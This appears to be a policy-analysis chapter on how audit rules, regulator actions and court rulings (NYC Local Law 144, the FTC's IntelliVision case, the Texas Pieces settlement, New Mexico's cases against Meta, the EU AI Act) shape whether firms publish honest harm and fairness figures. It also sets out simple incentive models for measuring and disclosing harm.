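A firm can defeat even a well-designed audit if it can choose whether the audit takes place, supply all the data itself or withhold the result. Laws and contracts can take these decisions away from the firm. They also determine the consequences of publishing a false figure.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was an early attempt to make firms publish a fairness metric. Since July 2023, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

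The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratios compare groups' selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group scoring above the median if it gives scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

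The median rule can hide disparities in the decisions that matter to applicants. If a tool scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 from each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are from group A and four from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the software's ranking before choosing can decide that the ranking is just one factor among several, and it doesn't have to explain this decision to anyone.

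For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the rules didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

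New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with the law. An audit by the New York State Comptroller (2025), *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city department responsible relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

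Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they were unlikely to file many complaints. The fines would be substantial if enforced. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost 500 + 364 × 1,500 = $546,500. But if the chance of being caught is one in 100, the expected fine is about $5,500, which may well be less than the price of an audit.

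One remedy would be to make every large employer file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. An employer could still lie, but that would be a specific false claim that an investigator could check against its software contracts.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient wherever the rules leave room for judgement.

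The housing-ad settlement limited this freedom slightly. Meta proposed the reviewer, Guidehouse, and pays it, but the Justice Department had to consent. The greater weakness is that Guidehouse works only from totals that Meta supplies. According to Imana and colleagues, it can't look inside Meta's systems, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. Its checks would expose an arithmetical error or a missed target, but it would be unlikely to notice if Meta's systems miscounted the impressions each group received. It also could not have discovered the higher costs that Imana and colleagues found by buying ads.

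In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give some outside assessors much better access. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

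An assessor with a fixed scope may be unable to investigate a problem that the parties didn't foresee when they wrote the agreement. Some redactions are harmless, but others can make a result useless. If a report says that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 40 of 2,000 conversations, deleting the 2,000 would prevent readers from calculating the rate. Assessors should be free to publish the number and location of redactions, and the general reason for each.

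An agreement should set a maximum delay for publication, because delays also cause harm. The benefits office in the earlier examples wrongly stops 50 payments a month, so holding back a report on its software for three months could mean another 150 households lose their money before the public learns of the problem.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access better than their independence, because bank examiners get their powers from the law and the bank can't dismiss them, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. METR's staff also mostly study how models behave. To count harm to users, they would need complaints, survey answers and a way to contact people some weeks after their conversations.

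### When the published number is the offence

Regulators can also act against the published claim itself. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, of deceiving customers. IntelliVision had advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias, but in tests by NIST the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants of those images.

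The resulting order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs across groups and requires the company to test competently before making such claims. It imposed no fine, though violating it could lead to one. A firm in this position could therefore advertise an unsupported claim for years and, when caught, have to do little more than stop making it.

Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries hardly ever contained a seriously harmful invention. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement, saying that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it defines and calculates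 any such metric in its marketing.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence the advertised rate would need. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe error in *n* randomly chosen summaries would be:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. To support the claim with 95% confidence, somebody would have had to check about that many summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. A hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who had checked them and what counted as severe.

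### The child-safety case against Meta in New Mexico

In 2026, New Mexico won far larger sums from Meta in two cases. It brought the first in December 2023, alleging that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's summary, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to teenagers' mental health and the levels of sexual exploitation, as KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported.

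To set the penalty, the jury had to choose a unit. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. This instruction appears in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. The jury arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum for each:

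75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

The 75,000 are teenagers whom Meta misled, whether or not they were harmed. For comparison, about 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico used Instagram each month in early 2024. The state had asked for more than $2 billion.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal term for unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. He found that the company's prevalence reports, which estimate how often users view content that breaks Meta's rules, were not enough to disclose the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. He did not find any prevalence figure false.

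One reason was that few people would find the reports, because Meta's home page didn't link directly to the section that contains them and app users had to go through several menus. The judge also relied on an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who said the reports assess Meta's compliance "with its own ability to detect problems". That criticism fits Meta's proactive rate better than prevalence, which doesn't depend on what Meta has already detected. But Lubin was right that teenagers can't learn the real extent of these problems from the reports, even if the figures are accurate, since prevalence leaves out anything Meta's rules allow and, on Instagram, private messages.

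Some of the evidence of harm came from outside Meta. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with a mental health concern, which implies that nearly half of all children in that age group had one (0.10 / 0.21 = 48%).

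Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes these problems. The judge found Ward's analysis reasonable and theirs too restrictive. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time can't rule out that unhappiness leads children to use social media more. His estimate also covers all social media, so Meta's share of the harm is smaller.

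### Targets without a monitor

Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had planned for 15 years of spending, but the judge allowed five and reduced the amount further because other companies share responsibility. He also ordered changes to the platforms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and a ban on romantic or sexualised conversations between minors and Meta's AI chatbots.

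Meta must file public reports on its compliance twice a year. One requirement is to improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% by the end of the five years. Meta has to report its current rate as the baseline.

A worst-case check would reveal several weaknesses in this target. If the baseline is 60%, a 5% improvement could mean 63% or 65%, depending on whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points. Meta measures its own baseline, and a low starting figure would make the target easier to reach. The number of images that get through could also rise even if Meta meets the target. If Meta detects 60% of 1,000 new images, it misses 400. If it later detects 63% of 2,000, it meets the target on the relative reading but misses 740. The detection rate also depends on an estimate of how many images Meta missed, so the estimation method should be public.

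Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance. He compared Meta to a polluting factory, where a monitor would usually check that known pollutants were within satisfactory levels. The state's monitor would also have chosen the pollutants and set the levels. He rejected the state's proposals for Meta's recommendation algorithms partly for the same reason, calling them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Someone who wants a court to enforce a measurement should therefore specify the metric, baseline and threshold at the hearing.

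Under the order, the state can ask any agency or expert to review Meta's compliance, and the judge can still appoint a monitor if a particular requirement keeps causing disputes. Meta must also keep its data library open to qualified researchers. University research boards will decide who is qualified and which research has merit, so Meta cannot turn away critics. However, researchers still depend on the data Meta puts in the library.

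Meta said it would appeal both the March verdict (Fox Business, *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators*, 2026) and the August ruling. It said it had "been transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors" (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). The five-year period will pause during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The measures apply only in New Mexico, as Huamani and Schuettler point out.

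The two sums total $942 million, and Meta's share price hardly moved. The company made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, so the total is 1.6% of that, or less than six days' profit.

### The privacy case

The second case concerned what Facebook had told users about their data and about how it moderated content. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm used data from about 87 million Facebook profiles to target advertisements. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that in September a jury found wilful violations in five categories: users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the investigation Facebook had promised after the scandal.

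The jury counted about 43.9 million violations. In October, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that they justified the maximum of $5,000 each, almost $219.5 billion, and then reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Mathew pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had kept making promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Mathew said the communications were part of a strategy "designed to mislead the public" (Picchi, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*).

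It is unclear whether any of the 26 statements contained a harm statistic. Meta publishes prevalence figures for hate speech, but the jury's categories would also cover a false promise to enforce its rules equally. So in neither New Mexico case is the company known to have been punished for a false harm statistic. In both, the company was punished for broader assurances that its own information contradicted.

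The penalty is open to challenge partly because of how violations were counted. The jury found roughly 20 for each of New Mexico's about 2.1 million inhabitants. Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm from them. It also argued that a huge fine would violate constitutional limits, and asked for at most $3.45 billion, or $79 per violation. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to impose "a tax on speech", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026).

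Meta will appeal, and legal experts think it has a strong basis for seeking a reduction in the penalty (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The appeal could take years, with interest of 15% a year. Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor that the state requested.

Other governments got much less. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases brought by 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. A company considering a misleading statement can't predict whether it will cost $10 million or $25 billion. That uncertainty may deter a cautious company, but a confident one can assume it will pay the smaller amount.

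### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act could in principle make penalties more predictable, but many of its most relevant duties do not apply yet. Its first bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Companies that provide general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of people, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

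The duties for high-risk systems would matter more to the applicants and claimants in this report's examples, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys.

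Providers of high-risk systems will then have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions, monitor it after release and report serious incidents. But most providers of hiring and credit software will assess their own compliance, and the Act doesn't require them to publish how many people their systems have wrongly rejected.

Under the Act, a company that gives authorities misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller firms). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €100 million. If the company stood to gain €10 million from a false answer, that fine would deter it only if the chance of exposure were above one in ten. The penalty covers statements to authorities, so a misleading advertisement would fall under consumer law instead.

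### Does liability teach firms not to measure?

Companies can also conclude from these cases that it is dangerous to know about a harm, because their own research can be quoted against them in court. Biedscheid's findings against Meta cite the company's internal research. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviours associated with problematic use. A 2019 document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.

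The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose a study costs *c* and is worth *V* to the firm, for example because it helps improve the product. It will find a serious harm with probability *h*. If it does, the result will reach a court with probability *q* and add *L* to the firm's liability. A firm that cares only about money will do the study if:

V > c + h × q × L

If the study is worth £2 million to the firm and costs £0.5 million, the firm would run it if it faced no liability. But if *h* is 0.5, *q* is 0.2 and *L* is £50 million, the expected liability is £5 million, and the firm will prefer not to run it. Meta's decision to stop the survey that produced its internal figures on bad experiences fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits was the reason.

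However, not knowing about a harm does not always protect a company from liability. New Mexico's public nuisance statute applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", but the older common-law version has no such requirement, and Biedscheid found Meta responsible under both. In the IntelliVision case, the company had measured too little to support its claims. A firm that wants to advertise its product as safe or unbiased therefore has good reason to test it. A firm could avoid both risks by measuring nothing and claiming nothing, but the public would then have no information.

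Abolishing liability would restore the incentive to measure but remove much of the reason to act on the results, so it is better to make measurement compulsory. If failing to do the study carried an expected penalty of £4 million, the firm in the example would expect to pay £6 million if it skipped the study and £5.5 million if it did it, so it would go ahead. An outside body could also do the measuring, so that the firm could not avoid learning about harm by refusing to measure it.

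The law could also treat honest reporting more leniently than concealment. Suppose the benefits office discovers that it wrongly stopped 600 payments, costing claimants €900,000. If it publishes the number promptly, it should have to repay the claimants but face no further penalty for what it disclosed. If it reports only 300, it saves €450,000 in repayments. If an inspector has a one-in-four chance of finding the other 300, the penalty for concealing them has to exceed €1.8 million to make the lie unprofitable. The lenient treatment should end if the office keeps using the software without fixing it. Otherwise, the office could go on harming claimants with no penalty beyond repayment, as long as it published the number of victims each year.
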